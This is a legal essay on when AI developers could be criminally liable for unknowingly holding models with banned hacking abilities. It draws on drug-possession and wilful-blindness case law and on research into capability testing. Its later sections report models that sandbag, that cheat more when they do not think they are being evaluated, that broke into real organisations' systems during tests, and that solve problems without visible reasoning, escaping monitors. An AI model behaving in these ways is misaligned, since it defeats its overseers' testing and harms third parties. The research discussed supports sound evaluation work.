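Canada's Supreme Court adopted a similar rule almost four decades before *Staples*. In *Beaver v R* (1957), two brothers sold heroin to an undercover police officer. One of them, Louis Beaver, said he thought the packet held milk sugar and that they were cheating the buyer. The trial judge told the jury that this belief was irrelevant to possession. The Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two and quashed his conviction for possession, though he remained guilty of selling a narcotic because he had presented the powder as one. Alexi's *The law of possession in Canada* credits the case with the rule that a person who handles a thing possesses it only if they know what it is and have some control over it.

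Justice Cartwright, writing for the majority, had to address older cases in which butchers and grocers were liable whatever they knew. He saw little similarity between the narcotics offence and a law against selling unsound meat. Alexi's *What is the difference between a criminal offence and a prohibition* reproduces the passage from a later Saskatchewan judgment. A legislature that wanted to hold AI developers liable regardless of what they knew would presumably make its statute more like the meat law, with inspections and modest fines instead of prison.

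The best-known Australian case is about whether the accused knew the drugs were there at all. In 1982 customs officers found 2.788 kilograms of heroin under a false bottom in the bag of a man who had flown from Kuala Lumpur to Melbourne, according to Case Judgments' *He Kaw Teh v The Queen*. He said he had not known about it. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *He Kaw Teh v R* (1985) reports the High Court's ruling that, for a grave offence, courts presume the prosecution must prove a guilty mind even if the statute does not mention one, and that possession requires knowing the goods are in one's custody. Heroin under a false bottom is closer to a backdoor that an outsider has planted in a model than to an ability the model acquired in training. The case is therefore better support for presuming that a guilty mind is required than for any particular standard of how well a developer must understand its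 own model.

Some laws make the accused disprove knowledge. The trial judge in *Tabe v The Queen* (2005), another Australian case, told jurors to acquit if the accused had persuaded them that he honestly and reasonably believed an envelope did not contain the drug. A Hong Kong ordinance, as a judge explained it to jurors in *Lee Sik Cheung And Others v The Queen*, went further. It presumed that a person holding a shipping document for a suitcase of clothes knew about any drugs in the suitcase, and knew what the drugs were, until that person proved otherwise. A similar AI law would presume that whoever held the hosting contract for a set of weights knew what the weights could do.

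Britain's defence under section 28 of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 also puts a burden on the accused, though since *Lambert* this has only been a burden of producing evidence. The defence fails if the accused had reason to suspect that they had a controlled drug. A person who thought their heroin was cocaine has no defence, much as in *McFadden*.

"Reason to suspect" makes section 28 much stricter than *Staples* or *Beaver*. Louis Beaver needed only to have believed, however foolishly, that he had milk sugar. Under section 28 he would also have needed to show that nothing about the packet, the price or his brother's business ought to have made him suspicious. An AI developer would similarly have to answer for warning signs that it never noticed. It could offer a thorough set of negative tests as evidence in its defence, but if it had never tested, it would have only its own word to offer.

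### Proving what a developer knew

Defendants seldom admit what they knew, so juries infer it from circumstances. In *Staples*, the government warned that a knowledge requirement would make convictions too hard to obtain. Justice Thomas disagreed, because a gun may have outward signs of what it is and firing an automatic weapon makes its nature obvious at once. In *McFadden*, the Court listed other circumstances that had served as proof, including hiding one's activities, evading the police and knowing that a substance gives a high like a controlled drug's. McFadden had compared his products to cocaine and crystal meth while labelling some of them "not for human consumption", a phrase that echoed the statute.

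Using an AI model is not evidence that its developer knows about a latent ability, in the way that firing a gun is evidence that its owner knows how it fires. A model can draft emails for millions of people without ever showing that it can break into a network, so a developer may use its own product constantly and learn nothing about that ability. The model's weights have no outward signs of it either. However, developers record their work in far more detail than gun owners do.

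The strongest evidence of the developer's knowledge would be a test log showing that the model had broken into a well-defended network, along with a message in which someone discussed the result. A log alone is weaker evidence because automated tests can produce more text than anyone reads, and an unread entry doesn't show that the developer knew what the model had done. A prosecutor would look for a response to the result, such as a meeting about it or a decision to repeat the test with weaker tools.

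Internal forecasts are weaker evidence, because they are about what a model will probably do. If a developer's researchers predicted a 90% chance that the next model would be able to break into networks, and its programming scores then matched their predictions, a jury might well infer that they believed the model had the ability. A 30% forecast would show only that they were aware of a risk. A low estimate written before training can also mislead in the developer's favour, because it does not show what the staff believed after seeing the results.

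Results from similar models fall somewhere in between. Suppose a rival announces that its model, which is about the same size and trained on similar data, can break into well-defended networks when given a particular scaffold. A developer that reads the announcement has reason to suspect the same of its own model, which is all that section 28 requires. Under *Staples* the prosecution would need more, because models with similar scores on general tests can differ in particular skills. The inference is much stronger if the two models share base weights and differ only in light fine-tuning.

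Precautions are the most ambiguous evidence. A developer that trains its model to refuse hacking requests, limits access and copies the wording of the ban into its terms of use might be hiding a known ability, or it might be taking the steps any prudent company would take if it feared the model had that ability. McFadden's labels were incriminating partly because they contradicted his sales talk. A prosecutor would want a similar contradiction from a developer, such as a public statement that the model had no offensive skills and a private presentation advertising them to a military customer.

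### Rifle or grenade

Thomas called the holding in *Staples* narrow and said it depended on the kind of device Congress had regulated and what people could reasonably expect when dealing with it. Guns were common and lawful, so owning one did not give people reason to expect strict regulation. He accepted that machine guns, sawn-off shotguns and artillery pieces might be different, because their owners, like owners of grenades, could expect strict regulation. If a court put frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) in the same class as grenades, it might require a developer to know only that it had a frontier model, which all five developers know.

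A prosecutor could not reach that result with *Freed* alone, because the defendants in that case knew they had exactly what the Act regulated. The prosecutor would have to combine it with *Balint* and argue that anyone who deals in frontier models must find out at their own risk what each one can do.

There is a good case for treating a frontier model like the grenade. The few organisations that can train one are run by professionals who write publicly about the danger, as Google DeepMind has. A company that tests for an ability because it fears the consequences has little reason to be surprised when a legislature regulates it. Frontier models have also existed for only a few years, so they lack the tradition of private ownership that protected Staples. Even a long tradition may not be a reason to expect no rules. Stevens observed that Americans also own cars widely and lawfully, yet nobody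 concludes from this that cars need no registration.

The first argument for comparing a frontier model to the rifle rather than the grenade is that its owner may be unable to see what makes it prohibited. People who know they have a grenade know what makes it dangerous, because it is made to explode. Someone who knowingly has a frontier model knows that it is useful for programming, translation and many other lawful jobs, but a prohibited model may look exactly like a permitted one. The class of models that a rule should cover is also hard to define. A rule for "AI models" would cover students and hobbyists who download weights, and they are in much the same position as someone who inherits a rifle. A rule for frontier models would need a boundary, and Thomas refused to build a knowledge requirement on a category that the statute had not defined. A legislature could define one, for example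 by setting a threshold for the computing power used in training.

The rifle is the better comparison for an offence that carries a prison sentence. Requiring owners to find out what they have, at their own risk, makes sense only if they can. A gunsmith could have opened Staples's rifle and seen the military parts, yet the Court would not send Staples to prison for failing to look. The careful developer did look for the capability and failed to find it with the best methods available.

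Supporters of the grenade comparison can reply that nobody has to build a frontier model, so a developer that can't establish what its model does should not have one. That is a serious argument for restricting frontier development, but a legislature that accepts it should say so openly, by requiring a licence before training or by stating that ignorance is no defence. Thomas made the same point about guns, noting that Congress remained free to remove the knowledge requirement explicitly.

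### The five developers

The verdicts below cover the eight months before the outsiders' discovery. The middle column shows the verdicts under the rule in *Staples*, and the last column shows those under a rule modelled on section 28.

| Developer | Prosecution must prove knowledge | Reason to suspect is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Guilty: it saw the model do what the law forbids | Guilty |
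| Warned | Probably not guilty, unless the court treats wilful blindness as knowledge | Guilty: the specialist gave it a reason to suspect |
| Cursory | Not guilty | Probably guilty if similar models were known to have the ability |
| Careful | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Unaware | Not guilty | Probably guilty on the same condition as the cursory developer |

The knowing developer's best defence is that it changed its mind because the first break-in looked like a fluke, or involved an earlier version of the weights, and the official tests reassured it. A jury would want to know why those tests used weaker tools. If the staff chose them to get a clean result, that choice would be further evidence that the developer knew.

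The warned developer's guilt depends largely on how it understood the word "probably". The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the developer could be guilty if it trusted the specialist and took the warning to mean near-certainty. It would not be guilty if it thought the specialist was exaggerating.

Section 28 is hardest to apply to the careful developer. If similar models had the ability, the developer had reason to suspect its own model before testing it. The negative results were good evidence against that suspicion, but the developer knew that tests can miss an ability. If a court counted any remaining doubt as "reason to suspect", it would convict every developer that understood the limits of testing. The court would do better to ask whether, after the tests, a reasonable developer would still have thought the ability likely enough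 to investigate further.

The unaware developer's ignorance protects it under *Staples* only until it learns of the outsiders' results, after which it has a limited time to give up the model. It does badly under section 28 because it never asked about an ability that other developers were already looking for.

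## What capability tests can tell a developer

The careful developer's defence rests on a clean test result, and the cursory developer may cite one too. The strength of this evidence depends on how often tests miss an ability the model has. Researchers have started to measure this, mostly by hiding a known ability in a model and checking whether testers can recover it.

### How an evaluation works

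A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what harm a model could do if it, or a person using it, tried. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, distinguish this from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model is inclined to do harm. The ban in the running case covers what a model can do, so a prosecutor would mainly want the capability results.

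Testers begin by breaking the feared ability into skills. For hacking, Shevlane and colleagues list finding vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them, and making good decisions inside a network while evading detection. The testers then build tasks that require those skills and have a clear sign of success. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model must retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network.

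Next, the testers switch off the safeguards that would block hacking requests, connect the model to tools and sometimes fine-tune it. They run each task many times because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. They also read the transcripts to see how it got its results. The developer compares the scores with a threshold, ideally one it set in advance, and decides whether to go on training, add safeguards or release the model.

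The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test of this kind on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model attempted a capture-the-flag challenge 43 times with its hacking safeguards disabled. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of the runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

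Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing smaller models before a big training run, then testing the new model at intervals during training and again before release. They want testing to continue after release because users find new ways of prompting a model and developers update it. In the running case, someone who kept testing the published weights might have found the ability before the outsiders did.

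### Why failure proves less than success

A model that retrieves the flag has shown that it can, provided the testers rule out other explanations, such as the solution being in the training data or the model finding a shortcut that no real network would offer. Even a genuine success in a simulated network may not meet the legal description. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, gives the failure of benchmarks to capture real-world complexity as a main reason good standard tests are hard to build.

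A failure has many more possible explanations than a success. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused the task, misread the instructions, lacked a tool it needed or run into a fault in the test software. The testers may also have stopped too early. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. With 43 attempts, the figure falls to about 1%.

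*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it, in terms that happen to resemble the law's. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. To show that a model does not possess a capability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

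Their definition leaves out abilities that appear only after further training. The outsiders in the running case trained the model a little further, so by this definition the original weights might not have possessed the ability. A legislature that adopted the researchers' terms without noticing this would exempt many of the published models it was worried about.

### Planting an ability and looking for it

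Natural cases of a missed ability are hard to study because nobody knows what the testers overlooked. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore created cases artificially, by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

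Fine-tuning on good worked examples brought scores close to those achieved with the password on every task except explaining errors. When the task called for a long answer, one example was often enough to recover most of the ability, while MMLU required a few hundred.

When the researchers fine-tuned on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the scores often stayed far below what the password would have unlocked, however many examples they used. They pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3's hacking and weapons-related abilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude, which made the results weaker evidence of what Claude 3 could do. Rewarding correct answers instead of supplying examples often worked, but it did badly on mathematics when the model's starting answers were so poor that there was little to reward.

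These failures matter for the hypothetical ban because the best human hackers may not be able to write worked examples of what a leading model could do. Testers would then have to train the model with rewards instead. Hacking suits that method fairly well because a computer can check whether the model got the flag, but the model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reinforce.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic made the problem harder by setting two teams against each other. A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on a test. A red team prepared five models. Two, both versions of Llama-3.3-70B, underperformed on some tests, and the other three were honest decoys with odd habits. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

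The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. The team was then allowed to train the models, and in another 80 hours it found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

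Recovering the ability was much easier than detecting the sandbagging. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. The blue team still struggled because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it could not conclude from a higher score that a model had been sandbagging. A developer that only wants to know how capable its model can become may not care whether training recovered the ability or added it, but a court deciding whether the ability was already in the weights would.

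Training on examples from other tasks did not restore the hidden performance. The unaware developer, which tested only writing and arithmetic, would therefore have been unlikely to discover an ability to attack networks, however thorough its tests were.

Fine-tuning on a few good examples may not be enough, although the results of 2024 and 2025 might suggest that it is. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four open-weight models to do badly and compared several ways of getting them to answer correctly. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions each model answered correctly. The fine-tuning figures are averages over five runs of a light form of training on four examples.

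| Model | Told to do badly | Five examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 74% |

A tester who only wrote prompts would have recovered almost nothing from Llama and made Mistral look worse than before, but would have done better on Qwen than a tester who used fine-tuning. Prompting also beat fine-tuning on two password-locked Mistral models, where fine-tuning reached averages of only 18% to 39% and examples in the prompt reached 51% and 58%. Results from ordinary fine-tuning varied widely between runs, so a tester who trained the model only once might have gotten an unusually low result.

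Niyigaba and colleagues also tried their own method, which adjusts the small parts of the network whose activity changes most when the model underperforms. It reached about 52% on both password-locked models and was far more consistent between runs. A careful developer should presumably try several methods, repeat them and believe the highest score. In the running case, the cursory developer tried only one method, probably the weakest.

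Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a planted ability may be easier to recover than one a model picked up by accident, because the password-locked models had practised the hidden skill. When they locked small models from the start of training instead of afterwards, recovery took two to four times as many examples. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might resist elicitation in ways that a password-locked one does not.

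None of these experiments measures how much better tools would improve a model's performance. AISI considers scaffolding a key factor in advancing the frontier, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the gain varies so much between models and tasks that a developer can't apply a standard correction to a low score.

### Models that recognise a test

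Testers have another problem when a model can tell that it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic had examined the model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice the model made in 43% of automated audits of its behaviour, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

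*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some evidence on the size of the effect. It reports a quick experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. The model cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

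Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. A correct description moved the results substantially one way, and an incorrect one moved them the other way.

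All of this concerns how models choose to behave. It is a good reason to distrust an alignment test that finds no problems, but the running case is about ability, and a model that suspects a test may still hack as well as it can. That seems to have happened in AISI's July test of Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. The suspicion did not stop the model from trying, so it gave the testers no reason to think they had underestimated the model's skill.

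A model would hold back on a capability test only if it had some reason to score low. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models deliberately underperformed in a contrived setting without being told to. It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary capability tests.

Testers can look for signs of it in the reasoning that a model writes down, but this check is becoming less dependable. In the AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take up to about six minutes. Finding nothing suspicious in a model's written reasoning therefore gives a developer weaker evidence with each generation of models.

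### Abilities and incidents found late

The clearest example of an ability found after release is a harmless one, arithmetic. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to one set of arithmetic problems raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model already on the market from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to its weights. Anyone who had tested the model only with plain questions would have reasonably but wrongly concluded that it was bad at arithmetic.

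A more recent case is closer to the hypothetical ban, although Anthropic overlooked an incident rather than an ability. During a hacking test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's system. A misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet, though its instructions said it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts that July and found three such incidents, but missed this one because the search left out some transcripts. Anthropic found this fourth incident in August, while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluator.

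For seven months, the company had a record of its model breaking into somebody's system but did not know about the break-in. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed.

### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

Developers sometimes have to act before their tests give a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it applied them as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as it had for every earlier model. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had the ability. The protections included filters aimed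 at weapons-related questions and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

This is a sixth possible developer, which falls between the warned developer and the careful one. It tested seriously, remained unsure, and took precautions to limit the danger. Under *Staples* it would not be guilty of possessing a prohibited model, because being unable to rule out an ability is well short of knowing that it exists. Under a rule modelled on section 28, its public statement would be strong evidence that it had reason to suspect the ability. Its precautions would not end its possession, but they would help it under a recklessness rule, because they bear on whether the risk it took was justified.

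Anthropic kept ASL-3 protections for later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The uncertainty was then about a higher threshold, and by November 2026 the company had to decide whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2, its second biology threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used the model on biology problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but they gave none of the reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold.

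Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have led to the opposite decision, and doubted that this kind of exercise would reveal a dangerous model in advance. Unless a developer decides before testing which result would count as dangerous, a prosecutor would also find it hard to prove that the developer knew its model was dangerous.

### What a clean result is worth

A developer can express its doubt as a probability and update that probability with a test result. Suppose it starts with a 30% probability that the model can break into well-defended networks. Its basic test detects the ability 60% of the time when the model has it, and never gives a false alarm.

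Imagine 1,000 models in the same position. Three hundred have the ability, and the test catches 180 of them and misses 120. The other 700 lack the ability and all pass. Of the 820 models with a clean result, 120 have the ability, so the probability has fallen from 30% to about 15%. In general, if the starting probability is p and the test's detection rate is d, the probability after a clean result is

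p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose the developer then hires outside experts, whose test detects the ability 90% of the time and is independent of the basic test. The experts catch 108 of the 120 models the basic test missed, leaving 12. The probability that a model has the ability after two clean results is 12 in 712, or about 2%.

The table applies the formula to different amounts of testing. The right-hand column is for a developer that starts with more reason to suspect its model has the ability, perhaps because several rivals have found it in similar models. The detection rates are invented.

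| Testing, with clean results | Detection rate | Starting from 30% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30% | 80% |
| An afternoon of questions without tools | 10% | 28% | 78% |
| Basic test | 60% | 15% | 62% |
| Basic test and expert test, if independent | 96% | 2% | 14% |

An afternoon of questions barely changes the cursory developer's evidence, so any reason it had to suspect its model would remain nearly as strong afterward. The warned developer is in a worse position. Even if the specialist gave the warning without knowing about the routine tests, a clean basic test would lower an 80% probability that the model has the capability only to about 62%. That may or may not be a "high probability" in the legal sense, but the developer could not say that its tests had resolved the specialist's concern.

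The 2% figure assumes that the two tests are independent, which means that the experts are as likely to catch an ability the basic test missed as any other. Often the tests are not independent, because both teams may use the same scaffold or published attack methods, and a model that refuses or holds back in one test will probably do so in the other. If the expert test still detects 90% of capable models overall, but the basic test misses every capable model that the expert test misses, then 30 of the 300 capable models would pass both tests. The probability that a model which passed both is capable would then be 30 in 730, or about 4%.

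Testers may also overestimate the detection rate, because they can measure it only on abilities they already know about, such as planted ones, and those may be the easiest to find. If the experts catch only half of what the basic test missed, the developer still has about an 8% chance of holding a prohibited model. If their test effectively repeats the basic one, the chance stays at 15% and the developer has paid for two tests. The developer can reduce this problem by giving the outside experts different tools, asking them to devise their own approach before they see the earlier results, and letting them fine-tune the model if the first team only wrote prompts.

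The careful developer can fairly claim that the remaining probability was low, but it would be unwise to give an exact figure, because the rate at which tests detect a natural ability is a guess. The unaware developer never estimated the probability. Under a negligence rule, a court would have to decide what probability a reasonable developer would have started from, based on what was publicly known about similar models when the developer released its own.

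## Suspecting a capability and not looking for it

A model may pass a basic test and still have a 15% chance of being prohibited. Its developer can then pay for a better test or choose not to find out. If liability requires knowledge, not finding out looks safer. Courts have partly closed this loophole with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which they treat some people who avoided learning a fact as if they had known it.

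### The hidden compartment

The leading US case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), in which Judge Browning wrote for nine of the thirteen judges who heard the appeal. Jewell and a friend were in a Tijuana bar when a stranger offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell took the job. At the border, customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

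Jewell testified that he had not known about the drugs. According to a drug enforcement agent, he said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He didn't find anything and assumed the border officers wouldn't either. He admitted at trial that he had seen "a void" in the trunk and had not investigated it.

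The trial judge told the jurors they could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance resulted entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. Browning upheld this instruction because he considered deliberate ignorance as culpable as knowledge, and because people commonly say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He added that many couriers could truthfully deny positive knowledge of their loads, and that drug traffickers would make full use of that defence.

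Browning relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not. The drafters applied this rule to existing facts but not to the future results of a person's conduct, so it does not cover a forecast about a model still in training. Once the weights are finished, the model's abilities are existing facts, and the same forecast may help show what the developer believed about them.

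The exception for actual belief protects people who see that the evidence points one way but sincerely believe the opposite, even if their belief is unreasonable. A chief executive might accept that most models with similar scores can break into networks, but believe that the company's own model can't, because its engineers removed hacking material from the training data. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction on deliberate ignorance, which is based on *Jewell*, jurors also may not find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

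Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals court judge, dissented in *Jewell* with three colleagues. He argued that when a statute requires knowledge, judges cannot substitute another mental state, even one they consider equally blameworthy. He accepted section 2.02(7) as a definition of knowledge, but objected that the jury instruction left out both parts of it. The trial judge had not told the jurors that Jewell must have been aware of a high probability that drugs were present, or that they must acquit him if he actually believed there were none.

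Kennedy described a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child may deliberately take it home without finding out what is inside, but he is innocent unless he has reason to think it very probably contains drugs. Similarly, a company that adapts a small model for translation and tells its staff not to waste time on hacking tests has avoided learning whether the model can hack, but it didn't think that was likely.

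### The copied fryer

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in a dispute over deep fryers, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had agreed to supply fryers to an American company. It bought a fryer from a competitor, SEB, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any US patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion.

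Justice Alito, writing for eight justices, held that inducing others to infringe a patent requires knowledge, and that wilful blindness is enough to meet this requirement. It has two parts:

- The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning that fact.

The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". Alito rejected this standard because a known risk may not be highly probable, and a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. He still ruled against Pentalpha. Its chief executive held many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. Alito could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to create an excuse in case someone later sued.

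This was a civil case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The ruling was also the first in which the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge.

Kennedy, by now a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter. He repeated that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and pointed out that someone can think infringement highly probable but still conclude that a product does not infringe. He also objected that the Court had apparently endorsed the doctrine for criminal cases without hearing from criminal defence lawyers. He thought the doctrine was unnecessary because jurors can treat a person's efforts to avoid confirming a fact as evidence that they already knew it.

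A prosecutor could use that last point against the warned developer even in a court that rejected wilful blindness. The cancelled tests would be evidence that the developer was already sure of the result. But this argument would fail if the jurors believed the developer was unsure, which is the situation Browning had in mind when he wrote about couriers.

The Code and *Global-Tech* can lead to different verdicts. In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch imagines someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a suitcase contains drugs and has no feasible way to check. Sarch thinks this person is merely reckless, but that the Code would wrongly count them as knowing. They would not be wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*, because they did nothing to avoid learning the truth. A small company that strongly suspects that its model has a capability but cannot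 find anyone able to test for it is in the same position.

### How likely the developer must think it is

Neither case gives a number for "high probability". The warned developer would have estimated a probability of about 62% if it had started at 80% and adjusted for its clean basic test. That is close to the figure in Sarch's example, so jurors could reasonably call it high. Sarch puts a suspicion of 30% to 40% outside the Code's definition, so 15% would fall outside it too.

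Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 models, all 820 developers with a clean basic test cancelled the expert test because they feared what it would find. None would be wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*, since none believed the ability was highly probable. Yet about one in seven of them would have a prohibited model.

In *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, the philosophers Husak and Callender use a similar example to argue against requiring a high probability. A stranger offers each of two tourists $100 to carry a suitcase and won't say what it contains. They refuse, so he offers them two suitcases and promises that one is empty, without saying which. The tourists accept. Neither now thinks it highly probable that their own suitcase contains drugs, but Husak and Callender consider them just as wilfully ignorant as if they had accepted the first offer.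 With three tourists and two empty suitcases, each tourist would believe their own suitcase was probably harmless.

If there were seven tourists and six of their suitcases were empty, each tourist would run about the same risk as the developer at 15%. Husak and Callender would require a well-founded suspicion instead of a high probability, though they accept that there is presumably some minimum. Their definition might cover this developer, but a federal court would have to follow *Global-Tech*.

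A forecast can lead someone in the company to believe there is a high probability that a model will have a capability, but only if that person believes the forecast. Developers often predict a new model's scores by extending the trend from earlier models that used less computing power and data. Suppose they predict that the next model will complete 60% of a set of simulated attacks, up from 30%. A researcher who trusts the trend and thinks the simulations are as hard as attacking a well-defended network probably believes that the finished model will be able to attack one. If the researcher thinks the simulations are much easier, they may expect the higher score but have no firm view about real networks.

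Forecasts can also miss abilities. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, argues that this unpredictability may protect developers from conviction for crimes that require knowledge. That argument is weaker when the developer has acted on a forecast. A company that hired a sales team for a hacking product before training finished would struggle to convince jurors that it hadn't expected the model to be able to hack.

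### What counts as avoiding the answer

Cancelling a test is the clearest example of a deliberate step. Sarch describes a car company's chief executive who suspects managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on a new headquarters, never to mention the matter again and to avoid talking to engineers who might know. The warned developer did much the same when it cancelled the tests that a specialist had said would reveal the ability.

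The developer might reply that it cancelled the tests to save money or meet a launch date. Some federal appeals courts require proof that the defendant stayed ignorant to have a defence later, and Husak and Callender agree. Most courts do not require this motive, according to Sarch. He would also count a person as wilfully ignorant if they know that their choice will leave them ignorant, even if ignorance is not their aim. On that view, the budget is no excuse if the developer understood that it was giving up its only good chance to find out whether the model had the capability.

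Never commissioning a test is harder to classify. Alito wrote of "deliberate actions" and "active efforts", which suggests that doing nothing is not enough. But one of the decisions he cited as agreeing with his legal test described a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate". Jewell, too, just did not look inside the secret compartment. A developer that discussed a test, thought the ability highly probable and decided against testing has probably taken a deliberate step, while one that never thought of testing has not.

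Pentalpha chose a weak test when it hired a lawyer without telling him it had copied the fryer. A developer could do the same by paying outside experts to test its model while withholding the tools they needed or an earlier alarming result. Jewell also made a weak search, checking the glove box but not the suspicious gap in the trunk. A weak test can therefore be evidence of wilful blindness, but only if the developer knew it was weak. A developer that sincerely believed the clean result could rely on the actual-belief exception.

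Husak and Callender add that the person must have failed to use "reliable, quick, and ordinary" ways of learning the truth. Opening a suitcase meets all three conditions. Testing a model for hacking ability may take expert teams weeks and still miss something. Such testing was ordinary work at the leading AI companies by 2026, but not for a university group with one rented processor. If a court applied these conditions strictly, even a large developer could argue that its best tests were too slow and unreliable to count. A court would do better to ask whether the developer had a practical test that would have substantially changed its estimate of the model's ability.

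Husak and Callender also discuss a locked suitcase whose carrier has no key. The carrier can't look inside, but could have asked the person who handed it over what it contained. Likewise, a company that downloads someone else's model and can't test it properly could at least ask the original developer for its test results.

### Recklessness and small chances

Recklessness covers many of the risks that wilful blindness leaves out. A developer can be reckless if it consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its model has a capability, and if doing so is a gross deviation from law-abiding behaviour. It doesn't have to think the capability probable or do anything to avoid finding out.

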